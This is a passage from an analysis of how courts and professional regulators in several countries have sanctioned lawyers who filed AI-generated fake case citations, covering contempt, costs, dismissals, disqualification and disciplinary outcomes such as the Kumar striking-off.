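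None of these orders compensates the court for its own time. Judge Simone Bingham, who dealt with Singh in Australia, called it "unacceptable" that court resources went into fact-checking a lawyer's submissions, according to Neilson, and Grimshaw made a similar complaint in *Rodney*. The California judges in *Noland* could estimate the cost of that time and recover it through a fine. A judge who can only order costs can compensate the parties, but there may be no one to compensate if the judge finds the invented case before the other side has spent anything.

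## Contempt of court, and penalties that cost the client the case

A costs order repays the opponent but does little about a lawyer who may have lied to the judge. In England, the High Court holds such lawyers to account through its Hamid jurisdiction. This rests on the court's inherent power and is named after a 2012 immigration case, *R (Hamid) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. A judge concerned about a lawyer's conduct refers the papers to a designated Hamid judge, and serious cases can go to a Divisional Court of two or more judges.

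On 9 May 2025 two judges made such referrals over false citations. Ritchie referred *Ayinde*, after making the wasted costs order, and Mrs Justice Dias referred *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, heard both cases with Mr Justice Johnson on 23 May and gave the court's judgment two weeks later.

### The two English cases

Ritchie had not seen the lawyers' messages to one another in *Ayinde*, because they were still confidential. Without them, the law centre's paralegal seemed to have written the email that called the false citations cosmetic. By May the court could read the messages, which showed that the barrister, Forey, had drafted the email. The paralegal had asked Forey for copies of the five cases the day the council first queried them, the next day, and two weeks later. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre, approved Forey's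 draft and asked only for "I" to be changed to "we". Sharp found that the paralegal was not to blame.

Forey was still a pupil barrister, or trainee, when she appeared before Ritchie. She said that nobody had checked her written work during her second six months of training, although her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. She also changed her explanation for the invented cases, saying that she had never kept photocopies in a box and had compiled a digital list from various websites. The court could not examine the list because she had deleted it in April on a senior colleague's advice.

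She denied using AI for legal research, but the evening before the hearing she added that she might have used AI summaries in her Google results without realising what they were. Her solicitors searched the internet for the invented cases and found them only in Ritchie's judgment and reports about it. Forey also disclosed that she had cited nonexistent cases in another of the law centre's matters. She accepted that she had been negligent, but maintained that the legal principles she relied on were sound and that other cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to a tin with the wrong label and the right contents. Sharp thought that this showed "a worrying lack of insight".

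In the other case, Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million over a financing agreement. He did legal research with AI, and he and his solicitor, Hussain, used it in witness statements for an application about a time limit. Dias's judicial assistant checked the citations and concluded that the vast majority were "made up or misunderstood". One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias. Hussain reported himself to his regulator and withdrew from all litigation, and his barrister told the court that the conduct "could not be worse". Another barrister had read the papers earlier and advised against the application, apparently without pointing out that the cases were fake. Sharp did not refer that barrister to his regulator, because the barrister had not put anything before the court himself.

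### What an English court can do

The judgment sets out the court's powers, from a public rebuke to a police investigation, and gives some guidance on when to use them.

| Power | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | On its own, only in exceptional circumstances |
| Costs order or wasted costs order | For wasted costs, when improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused needless expense |
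| Striking out the case | When the false citations amount to an abuse of the court's process |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
| Contempt proceedings | When the lawyer may have known that the material was false, or had no honest belief in it |
| Referral to the police | When there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime |

The crime Sharp meant is perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A lawyer commits it by deliberately placing false material before a court to interfere with justice. Sharp expected such referrals to be extremely rare.

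To choose between these powers, a judge should consider seven factors:

1. the need to set proper standards and enforce them;
2. how the false material came to be before the court;
3. whether the lawyer gave the court and the other parties a prompt, complete and honest explanation;
4. anything the lawyer did to limit the damage;
5. the time and money other parties spent, and the court's own resources;
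6. the effect on the underlying case;
7. the court's general duty to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost.

Lawyers at the hearing argued that appearing before a Divisional Court and being criticised in a public judgment was already a heavy punishment, which made further steps less necessary. Sharp agreed that this had an impact, but held that admonishment alone would rarely be enough because fake material poses too great a risk to the administration of justice. English regulators had been warning about chatbots since 2023, and she took the two cases as proof that warnings were insufficient. She said future Hamid hearings could also examine whether heads of chambers and managing partners had met their responsibilities.

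### When a false citation is contempt

Contempt of court is conduct that interferes with the administration of justice, and an English court can imprison someone for up to two years for it. Deceptive court papers have long been covered. In *R v Weisz* (1951), the judges found a contempt where the papers had disguised a claim for an unenforceable gambling debt as a claim on an agreed account. Citing an invented case so that a judge will treat it as genuine can also be contempt, but negligence is not enough, and the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true.

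Ritchie found that Forey was indifferent to whether her cases were real. That came close to describing a contempt, because a lawyer who does not care whether cases exist lacks the honest belief, however foolish, of one who trusts a chatbot.

Before starting contempt proceedings, a judge asks first whether the lawyer may have committed a contempt, which is a fairly low threshold, and then whether proceedings would be worthwhile. An opponent or one of the government's Law Officers can also start proceedings.

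Hussain's case did not reach the second stage. Sharp was satisfied that Hussain had not known the cases were fake, partly because no one trying to deceive Dias would have shown her a fake decision attributed to her.

Forey's case passed the first stage because Sharp saw two possible explanations, and either would have been contempt. Either Forey had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement. Sharp gave less attention in her judgment to a third possibility, that Forey had copied AI summaries without recognising them. Her denial that she had used AI would then have been wrong but honest. The court had no evidence that the five cases had come from such a summary. But at a trial for contempt Forey would not have had to prove that they had, and the doubt might have cleared her.

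Sharp nevertheless decided not to bring contempt proceedings against Forey, for five reasons. The factual disputes were hard to resolve in a summary hearing, and the court could not examine the people who had trained and supervised Forey in a case against her alone. She had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator. She was very junior, working beyond her competence and in difficult circumstances. The court's main aim was to make sure lawyers understood the consequences of unchecked AI research. Sharp added that the decision was not a precedent.

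The first of those reasons will apply to many lawyers. Mr Justice Kerr had met the same difficulty a few months earlier in *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, where two people without a lawyer had relied on a summary of a nonexistent Court of Appeal case. They said that their "extensive legal network" had supplied it. Kerr decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt. A judge would have to be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that they knew the summary was fake. The judge could not make them say who had written it, which makes contempt harder to prove against people who do not explain where a fake came from.

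### Ko v Li

An Ontario judge began contempt proceedings, then ended them because of an explanation that turned out to be untrue. In *Ko v Li*, the Toronto lawyer Jisuh Lee filed a factum (a written argument) citing cases that no legal database contained. She also relied on two of them in her oral argument. Their links were dead or led to different cases, according to the Canadian law firm Cassels (2025). Extracts from the first ruling, published by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), show that Lee could not produce copies of the cases when Justice Myers questioned her. She said that her office did not usually use AI but that she would have to check with her clerk.

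In May 2025 Myers ordered Lee to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI Hallucinations* (2025), the ground for the order was a breach of an Ontario rule that requires lawyers to certify that the authorities in a factum are authentic. Lee apologised and promised that it would never happen again. She told the judge that she had delegated the factum to a student and had learned only later, from an assistant, that AI was involved.

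Myers accepted this. McCarthy Tétrault reports that he dismissed the matter on terms, taking into account Lee's corrective steps and the "notoriety" that press coverage had brought her. According to Barry Sookman's extracts from the second ruling, Myers would have asked at a full hearing only whether Lee had misrepresented the law to the court. He would not have examined how the error arose inside her firm, because the Law Society of Ontario regulates lawyers' wider professional duties.

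Lee had lied about that. Law360 Canada's *From hallucination to indictment* reports that the story about the student was exposed as false on 30 September, and argues that the court had put efficiency first and taken a lawyer's word. The criticism is fair, although it is easier to make in hindsight. Sharp's court could read the lawyers' emails as well as signed witness statements, and the emails changed its view of who had written what. A short statement from the student would have been an easy way to test Lee's account. If a finding of contempt depends on a lawyer's honesty, part of the court's job is to establish how the invented cases got into the document.

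### The invented witnesses in New Mexico

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons in contempt over a brief that contained invented evidence. Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer with more than 40 years' experience according to Internet for Lawyers, was handling the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

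The resulting brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people, about threats from Sandoval and about the killer's clothes, and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that Aarons admitted he had not checked the brief before signing it. He also admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the errors or the proceedings that followed, and had spoken only to members of the family.

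All five justices found Aarons in direct contempt, the American term for contempt committed in front of the judge, which a court can punish on the spot. They ordered him to pay $5,000 into a state bar fund that protects clients, referred him for discipline and barred him from appearing before them until that process ends. A 1973 decision had capped contempt fines at $1,000 unless the person had a jury trial, but the court later removed the limit in a case about an Albuquerque lawyer, the Grant County Beat reports.

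An English court would probably not have treated Aarons's mistake as contempt. He was grossly careless, but he seems to have believed the summary, which puts him closer to Hussain than to Forey. The New Mexico justices found it hard to accept that any lawyer could be so unaware of the risk in 2026. Justice Shannon Bacon told him that lawyers relying on hallucinations were "an above-the-fold story every single day". As the risk becomes more widely known, lawyers anywhere will find it harder to claim that they honestly believed unchecked output. English courts may therefore find more lawyers in contempt over time without any change to the test.

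Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. The court had found "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client".

To avoid penalizing Sandoval for the brief, the justices struck out everything filed in the appeal, appointed the public defender's office to represent him and allowed new briefs. His appeal will be delayed, but the court will still hear it.

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

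Clients in civil cases have sometimes fared much worse. Joanne Couvrette, an Oregon woman, sued her two brothers for $12 million, alleging that they had tricked their mother into giving up the family winery, according to the ABA Journal. Her main lawyer was Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, and her local counsel was Tim Murphy of Portland. Over five months, they filed three briefs on motions asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations.

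When the problem was discovered, the lawyers did not explain it. They offered to file a list of corrections if the brothers asked for sanctions. During the dispute that followed, evidence emerged that a client might have helped generate the citations with an AI tool. NWSidebar reports that Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke described this client as a "serial self-represented litigator".

In December 2025 Clarke struck out the three briefs and refused to let the lawyers file new ones. He then dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. He wrote that if the misuse of AI could ever justify ending a case, it did so here. He also fined Brigandi $15,500 under the Oregon Court of Appeals' tariff: $7,500 for the invented cases and $8,000 for the quotations.

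The brothers' legal fees cost the lawyers far more than the fine. A second order, in March 2026, brought the total to $110,204.38, of which $94,704.38 was fees, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) by Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal software. The case was still under way in October. Clarke penalised Murphy despite his argument, reported in Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*, that he took no part in the briefs and did not know that the local rules required him to review them.

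Another case in the same federal court shows that the lawyers' response mattered. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), a law firm filed a brief with two invented cases. The firm promptly admitted the problem and took its own steps to correct it, which satisfied the judge. Two invented cases are also far fewer than 15, so the firm's candour explains only part of the difference in outcome.

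### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The federal court in Manhattan that decided *Mata* has ended a defendant's case for the same kind of misconduct by its lawyer. In December 2024 two related toy companies called Flycatcher sued Affable Avenue LLC and others for trademark infringement and unfair competition. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, a sole practitioner, filed a motion to dismiss that cited nonexistent cases and contained false quotations.

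Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to show cause and warned that the penalties could include judgment against his client. Feldman used AI to write his response, which contained another false citation. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted a reply brief that cited another invented case. He had been checking his citations with AI programs, although he admitted that he could get access to Westlaw and Lexis. The National Law Review reports that Failla called the account he gave in court of his research "redolent of Rube Goldberg", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. According to the New York State Bar Association, he also pointed out that "only" 14 of his 60 cases were hallucinations.

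In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost on liability as if it had never defended the claim, and only the damages remained open. Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, because he knew or deliberately avoided learning that his citations were unreliable. She also found that he had repeatedly wasted the time of the court and the other parties, had never really corrected his mistakes, and was likely to make more. "This Court can do no more", she wrote in the opinion, which Law360 published. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes long extracts.

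She also let the lawyers who had exposed the false citations apply for their fees. In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay them nearly $39,000 and said he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Whether the client should lose

Failla's order sanctioned Feldman "by entering default judgment as to his client". The objection to such penalties is that they punish the client for the lawyer's conduct. Affable had hired Feldman to defend it, and lost its defence because of how he did the work. Rule 11 forbids judges to impose a monetary sanction on a represented client for a lawyer's unfounded legal argument, since lawyers are supposed to know the law and clients are not. A default judgment is not a fine, but it can cost the client much more.

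Failla answered that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. She relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of Link's injury claim after his lawyer missed a pretrial conference. The majority reasoned that Link had chosen the lawyer freely and could not escape the consequences. Justice Black dissented because he thought it unjust to punish a client who had done nothing wrong.

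The rule in *Link* makes sense when somebody innocent has to suffer for a lawyer's failure. If a lawyer keeps missing deadlines, either the client or the opponent will bear the loss, and the client picked the lawyer. With false citations, a judge rarely has to choose between the client and the opponent, because the judge can strike out the brief, make the lawyer pay the opponent's fees and decide the case on real law.

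The client's own conduct is a better reason, where there is evidence of it. A client who gives a lawyer invented cases is not an innocent victim. Clarke gave this as a reason for dismissing the winery claims, but the evidence showed only that one plaintiff might have been involved, and the dismissal ended the claims of all of them. Fault was much clearer in the English case of *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025). Bandla, a struck-off solicitor arguing his own appeal, cited 25 nonexistent cases and neither withdrew nor explained them after the regulator pointed them out. Mr Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of process, and Bandla lost the appeal.

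Judges also argue that nothing milder has worked. Failla's ruling strongly supports this argument, because Feldman filed two more false papers after she had threatened him with the penalty she later imposed. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports her conclusion about him in its title. But the extracts from her ruling describe warnings that failed, not lesser penalties that failed. Removing Feldman and giving Affable a month to find another lawyer would have stopped him just as surely. She went further to deter other lawyers, and it is uncertain how well that works when most of the loss falls on the client.

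Finally, the client can sue the lawyer for negligence, which Americans call malpractice. The Volokh Conspiracy presumes that this is Affable's remedy now. This remedy is limited. The client normally has to prove that the original case would have gone better with a competent lawyer, which means arguing the lost case inside a new one and paying another lawyer to do it. Affable would have to show that it had a good defence to the trademark claim. Even then, a judgment is only useful if the lawyer has insurance or money, and Feldman's conduct over the $39,000 is not encouraging. Couvrette would also have to explain her own side's part in the citations.

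Lawyers Mutual, which insures lawyers in North Carolina, told its members that the dismissal in *Couvrette* deserved more attention than the $110,000 and might be a sign of harsher penalties to come.

### Removing the lawyer and keeping the case

Disqualification, in which the judge removes the lawyer from the case, harms the client less. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama disqualified three Butler Snow lawyers. They were defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system, against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the other two had put their names to the motions without checking the citations. Manasco also publicly reprimanded the lawyers, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to show her ruling to their other clients, their opponents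 and the judges in their pending cases.

Manasco had considered a fine but thought it too weak, because lawyers had kept filing invented cases even as other judges fined them. Failla and Clarke also thought fines were too weak, but Manasco's penalty let Dunn keep his defence. The lawyers still lost the work and had to tell their clients why.

Aycock went further in *Withers* and removed the lawyers on both sides. Currier (2026), in *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiff and defense attorneys over AI errors*, quotes her calling it "an unusual scenario". Both clients had to start again with new lawyers, but neither lost the dispute because of the citations.

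Oregon's appeals courts have let one case with invented citations continue and dismissed another. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Court of Appeals ordered the appellant to explain why it should not dismiss the appeal, as Lagesen recounts, but the appeal went ahead with a new brief. Two months later, in June 2026, the state's Supreme Court dismissed a petition for a writ of mandamus in *Aldridge v. Tussing*, where the supporting papers contained nonexistent cases and invented quotations. It did so even though, according to the State of Oregon, the petitioners acknowledged the fabrications.

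The courts' orders differ mainly in whether the party could go on.

| Case | Who produced the false material | What the court did to the case | Could that side continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette* | The lawyers, perhaps with a client | Dismissed the claims for good | No |
| *Flycatcher* | The lawyer | Entered judgment against the client | Only on the amount of damages |
| *Bandla* | A former solicitor acting for himself | Struck out his grounds of appeal | No |
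| *Johnson v. Dunn* | The lawyers | Removed them | Yes, with other lawyers |
| *Sandoval* | The lawyer | Struck out the briefs and appointed a public defender | Yes |
| *Williams v. Honl* | The lawyers | Struck out the brief | Yes, with a new brief |

Hannah Payne, convicted of murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney near Atlanta, opposed the request with a brief that included nonexistent cases, and the trial judge used the brief in refusing a new trial. When Payne appealed, Leslie again cited cases that did not support her argument. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, cancelled the trial judge's order and sent the case back, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. The prosecution can still defend the conviction with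 real cases.

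## Referral to professional regulators and what came of it

Georgia's Supreme Court barred Deborah Leslie only from appearing before it, so she can still work in the state's other courts. Mealey's *District Attorney, Assistant Sanctioned For Fake Citations In Georgia Murder Case* (2026) reports that the justices were divided and that they also admonished the district attorney of her county. Federal courts face a similar limit because states license lawyers. The Ninth Circuit could bar Mike Sethi for six months, but only from its own cases. A judge who doubts that a lawyer is fit to practise anywhere can make a regulator referral, which sends the lawyer's conduct to the body that licenses or disciplines lawyers.

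### From complaint to penalty

A referral is a complaint that comes from a judge. The regulator still has to make its own inquiry and may decide to do nothing. In England a case against a solicitor can go through five stages:

1. A judge, an opponent, a client or the lawyer concerned reports the conduct to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).
2. The SRA investigates, which usually means reading the file and asking the lawyer to explain.
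3. It closes the case, settles it with a lighter penalty such as a rebuke, or decides to prosecute.
4. If it prosecutes, it sends written allegations to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, and the lawyer answers them in writing.
5. The tribunal holds a hearing, decides whether the SRA has proved its case and chooses a penalty, up to striking the lawyer off.

Barristers go through a similar process. The Bar Standards Board (2025) brings the charges, and a separate body runs the tribunals that decide them.

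Each stage takes time, even when the lawyer admits everything. Ignatius Etukudoh's case did not involve AI, but it began with a failure of supervision like those behind many false citations. In December 2022, an unqualified caseworker at his London firm filed a hopeless immigration application. An Upper Tribunal judge refused it and in May 2023 ordered the firm to pay £1,492 in wasted costs. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) reviewed the client's file and found poor drafting and missing documents. Etukudoh cooperated, apologised and changed his procedures. In August 2025, 27 months after the costs order, the regulator rebuked him and charged him £300 for the investigation, according to the SRA's *Ignatius Etukudoh* (2025).

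Unlike a fine or costs order, a disciplinary penalty can end or suspend a lawyer's career, or limit the kind of work they do and who supervises it. Regulators can also look beyond the case in which the false citation appeared. In *Ko v Li*, for example, Justice Myers left the question of what had happened inside Jisuh Lee's firm to the Law Society of Ontario.

English disciplinary tribunals decide whether misconduct is more likely than not, while contempt must be proved to the criminal standard. The doubts that might have cleared Sarah Forey of contempt over the *Ayinde* citations would therefore help her less before a tribunal. A regulator also does not have to prove that the lawyer knew a case was false, because carelessness can be professional misconduct if it is serious enough.

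Regulators do not normally compensate the opposing party for the hours spent looking for invented cases, so judges often order costs as well as referring the lawyer.

### The 42 reports and the warning notice

The SRA received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and some investigations were still open when it released the figure, according to the Law Gazette. Some reports concern supervision or lawyers who put confidential client information into public chatbots, rather than false citations. The total is therefore an upper limit on citation complaints in that year, and it excludes unreported cases.

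In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp asked the legal regulators to consider urgently what they could do beyond issuing guidance. The SRA published a warning notice on 17 August 2026. The notice is still guidance, but solicitors who do not pay proper regard to it are "at risk of disciplinary action".

In *Misuse of AI* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) leaves each firm to decide how to check AI output, but it expects solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a reference others can look up, and supports the argument. Relying on AI output is not a suitable defence. Supervisors may be in breach if they let a junior's false citations through, and firms need systems to prevent this. Most of these duties were already in the SRA's codes of conduct. The notice mainly adds a specific warning, which makes it harder for solicitors to plead ignorance.

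### Referrals by the Upper Tribunal

Many English referrals have come from the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber, which hears appeals and challenges to Home Office decisions. In 2025 it referred the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman to the Bar Standards Board. He had used ChatGPT to draft grounds of appeal that cited a fake case, and then failed to admit it. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* reports that the judges found he had "attempted to mislead the tribunal", but decided against contempt proceedings or a referral to the police because he had not known about ChatGPT's failings when he used it.

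Two more cases came before the chamber that autumn, and the Upper Tribunal decided them together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). In one of them, the immigration adviser and solicitor Tahir Mohammed had cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, but the reference he gave was for a dispute about equal pay for council staff. When the tribunal asked him to explain, he blamed human error and said "unequivocally" that no large language model had been involved. Three weeks later, after checking his browsing history, he accepted that AI was the only remaining explanation and guessed that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident.

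The judges tested this by asking Google's AI about *Horleston*. It named the judges who had supposedly decided the case, then named different ones when the question was rephrased. All of them could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

The judges did not refer Mohammed, but said they would have if he had not reported himself to both of his regulators the day before the hearing. Reporting himself did not spare him an investigation. It was hardly spontaneous, since he already knew that he faced a hearing about a possible referral. A regulator deciding how much credit to give him will have to weigh his early denial against his later openness.

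The other case concerned Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor with 15 years' practice who was responsible for his firm's compliance with professional rules. He had signed a claim form, and the grounds accompanying it cited four authorities with wrong references. Judge Blundell recognised one as his own decision, which the grounds attributed to the wrong court and cited for something he had not decided. Rasheed said that a part-time trainee had written the grounds using an old template, blogs and personal notes.

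Evidence at the hearing contradicted this account. The trainee was Rasheed's brother, who had a law diploma from 15 or 20 years earlier and had practised in Pakistan. Rasheed said that a spreadsheet recorded who had worked on each case, but when he handed over his laptop, the judges found no entry for this one. He then said that the firm had deleted the entry in March 2025, three months before it started the case. He could not say exactly how many other cases his brother had worked on. The judges referred Rasheed to the SRA.

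They also said that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, because the supervisor has also failed to train the junior. That ranking fits a firm where an unqualified relative drafts court documents alone, but not *Withers*, where the lawyers who wrote the false briefs were more at fault than the local lawyers who signed them.

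The judges signed their decision in November 2025, but the tribunal did not publish it until February 2026, according to Gazette.ie's *Solicitors under probe after false case citations* (2026). Until then, other solicitors could not learn from it.

### A large firm reports itself

Most of the English lawyers in these cases worked in small practices, but Pinsent Masons is an international firm. A junior solicitor there used AI to draft letters to the court in an insolvency case, *Cork v Smith*. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the firm first supplied fictitious citations and, after the error came to light, used AI again for a letter of explanation. That letter was also inaccurate and, in the judge's words, "muddied the waters".

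Judge Mullen publicly admonished Pinsent Masons in May 2026. Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* recounts that the firm apologised and reported the incident to the SRA. LawFuel reports that the matter before the regulator covers the firm and three of its solicitors. Sharp had wanted judges to rely on admonition alone only in exceptional cases, and Mullen did not have to do so because the firm had already gone to its regulator.

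Layla Parsons, a barrister not registered to practise, reported herself to the Bar Standards Board after citing four nonexistent cases in a family dispute about four children. She had first helped the mother as a lay advocate and later took part on her own behalf. She asked the judge not to name her, but he decided to do so, according to Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*.

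### The lawyers in Ayinde

In June 2025, Sharp's court referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board and her instructing solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Abid Hussain, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, had reported himself. Eighteen months later, neither regulator appears to have published an outcome for any of them.

The lack of an announcement does not mean the regulators have decided against discipline. Etukudoh's case took 27 months from the costs order to the rebuke, and its facts were simpler. Forey's case depends on the factual disputes that Sharp thought unsuited to a contempt hearing, and they are no easier for a regulator to resolve. A regulator may also close a case privately, so an investigation with no announced outcome is not necessarily still open.

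The Bar's rules will change on or around 1 February 2027. According to the Bar Standards Board's *Update on changes to improve our enforcement process*, the regulator will be able to seek immediate interim orders that impose only conditions on a barrister's practice. Such an order could require a senior colleague to check the barrister's citations during the investigation. Tribunals will also normally publish their results even when they dismiss the charges.

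### The first tribunal decision: Kumar

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's first decision on AI citations did not arise from a court referral. Abhishek Kumar was a registered foreign lawyer, a lawyer qualified abroad whom the SRA regulates in England. He was already defending himself before the tribunal over a criminal conviction when he sent it false citations. ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* highlights this in its title.

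Kumar was convicted of knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in Britain. The employee was a client whose immigration applications Kumar had handled, and Kumar paid him in cash. A criminal court sentenced Kumar to 150 hours of unpaid work in April 2024. The Solicitors Regulation Authority decided in November 2025 to prosecute him, according to its *Abhishek Kumar* (2026).

In March 2026, Kumar filed a written defence that cited four real cases. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) describes what was wrong with each:

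| Case | Problem |
|---|---|
| *SRA v Chan* | Wrong year and reference |
| *SRA v James* | The reference led to an intellectual property case |
| *SRA v Day* | Cited on proportionate penalties, which the case did not concern |
| *Baxendale-Walker v Law Society* | Cited for the regulator's duty to act fairly, when the discussion of fairness was about who should pay costs |

The SRA's barrister spotted the errors on 8 April and directed Kumar to *Ayinde*. Kumar replied by email the next day. He apologised, admitted that he had used AI, and offered what he said were corrections. He had written this email with AI as well. It gave another wrong reference for *James*, attributed words to the case that the SRA could not find in it, and put "prosecutor" in quotation marks as if quoting *Baxendale-Walker*, where the word never appears. On 13 April he admitted using AI a second time and said he did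 not have the expertise to verify its output. The SRA added a second charge to the one about his conviction.

| Stage | Charge over the conviction | Charge over the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | August 2020 | March and April 2026 |
| Written allegations | 8 January 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| Kumar's answer | 12 March 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Hearing | 29 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Written judgment | 25 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 |

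The first charge reached a hearing almost six years after the conduct, and the second, which concerned the citations, in under five months. The citation charge moved quickly because a prosecution was already under way, the SRA had received the false documents itself and Kumar admitted most of the facts. Regulators rarely have all those advantages when a judge refers a lawyer.

Kumar argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor, and that he had been out of practice and unaware of the warnings. The tribunal rejected this because he was a regulated lawyer, whatever his title. It also held that misleading a regulator or tribunal was no different in principle from misleading a court. The tribunal did not accept, on the basis of his doctors' notes, that illness had left him unable to meet his duties. The SRA's barrister accepted that it was mitigating that Kumar had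 acted for himself and not a client, but the tribunal disagreed because he stood to benefit from his misconduct.

The panel struck Kumar off and said it would have done so for either charge alone. The penalty is much harsher than anything an English court has ordered over false citations. The panel gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that Kumar made more errors of the same kind a day after the SRA had explained the earlier ones to him.

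The decision is an uncertain guide to later cases. Kumar had no lawyer to argue for a lighter penalty. The panel was also sentencing him for exploiting a vulnerable client, and it is hard to consider one charge entirely separately after hearing both. The decision also left other panels free to decide differently on other facts. The finding that he lacked integrity needed more explanation. In English professional law, integrity means meeting the profession's ethical standards, which require more than honesty, so a lawyer can lack integrity without lying. But the panel based its finding on Kumar's admissions, although he had admitted the errors and denied lacking integrity.

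The citation errors were less serious than those in *Ayinde*. All four cases existed, although Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* calls them fake. The panel accepted that inventing a case might be worse than giving it the wrong reference, and that typing errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. The panel's own judgment cites *James* inconsistently, as [2018] EWHC 3058 in one paragraph and [2018] EWHC 2058 in another.

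The Ontario tribunal only ordered Shahryar Mazaheri to pay costs, though he too had used AI in a dispute with his own regulator. His lighter penalty may be due as much to the type of proceeding as to his conduct, since the SRA had charged Kumar with misconduct over the citations, while the Ontario tribunal was deciding who should pay for Mazaheri's motions.

### South Africa, Australia and Canada

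South African judges have referred lawyers to professional regulators even after accepting that they meant no harm. In *Northbound Processing v South African Diamond and Precious Metals Regulator*, decided in Johannesburg in June 2025, the written argument contained several fictitious citations from an AI tool called Legal Genius. Counsel blamed time pressure and oversight. The senior advocate had assumed the drafting team's citations were accurate and had not checked them, according to VDMA's *South African Courts Weigh In on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

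The lawyers had not mentioned the fictitious cases in their oral argument, but Acting Judge Smit did not think this helped them, because judges rely on written argument at least as much. He referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council for investigation, as Judge Bezuidenhout had done in *Mavundla*. A South African lawyer can avoid paying costs personally and still face a disciplinary inquiry over an honest mistake. The low threshold makes sense if the purpose is to let the Council investigate, but it makes a referral weak evidence of how badly the judge thought the lawyer had behaved.

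In the Australian case *Dayal* (2024), a Victorian solicitor gave a family court judge a list of authorities produced with LEAP's AI software, and neither the judge nor her staff could find them. He apologised, but the judge referred him to the state's legal regulator in August 2024. A year later, the Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of his practising certificate. He can no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and must work as an employee under supervision for two years, with quarterly reports to the Board.

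Those limits address the cause of the problem better than a fine would, because another lawyer can then check his work. They are also severe for a sole practitioner who made one mistake and apologised, because he has to close his business and find an employer willing to supervise him.

In Canada, the law society's tribunal suspended Lee, the lawyer in *Ko v Li* who had falsely blamed a student for her invented authorities. She told the tribunal that she had not understood how AI worked or known about hallucinations until the judge questioned her, and had then been too surprised and embarrassed to respond properly. Gazette.ie's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* reports that the tribunal called her "repeated instances of dishonesty" extremely serious lapses of integrity. The tribunal considered a harsher penalty, but took into account that Lee was near the end of her career, genuinely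 sorry and still facing contempt proceedings.

Lee's lies did her more harm than the false citations. If she had told Myers the truth in May 2025, the tribunal would have dealt with only an unchecked document and an apology.

### American suspensions

US regulators have been slower than judges to settle on a response. In April 2026, California Courts Newsroom's *'Figuring Out How to Deal With This'* described courts across the country as unsure how aggressively to pursue formal discipline.

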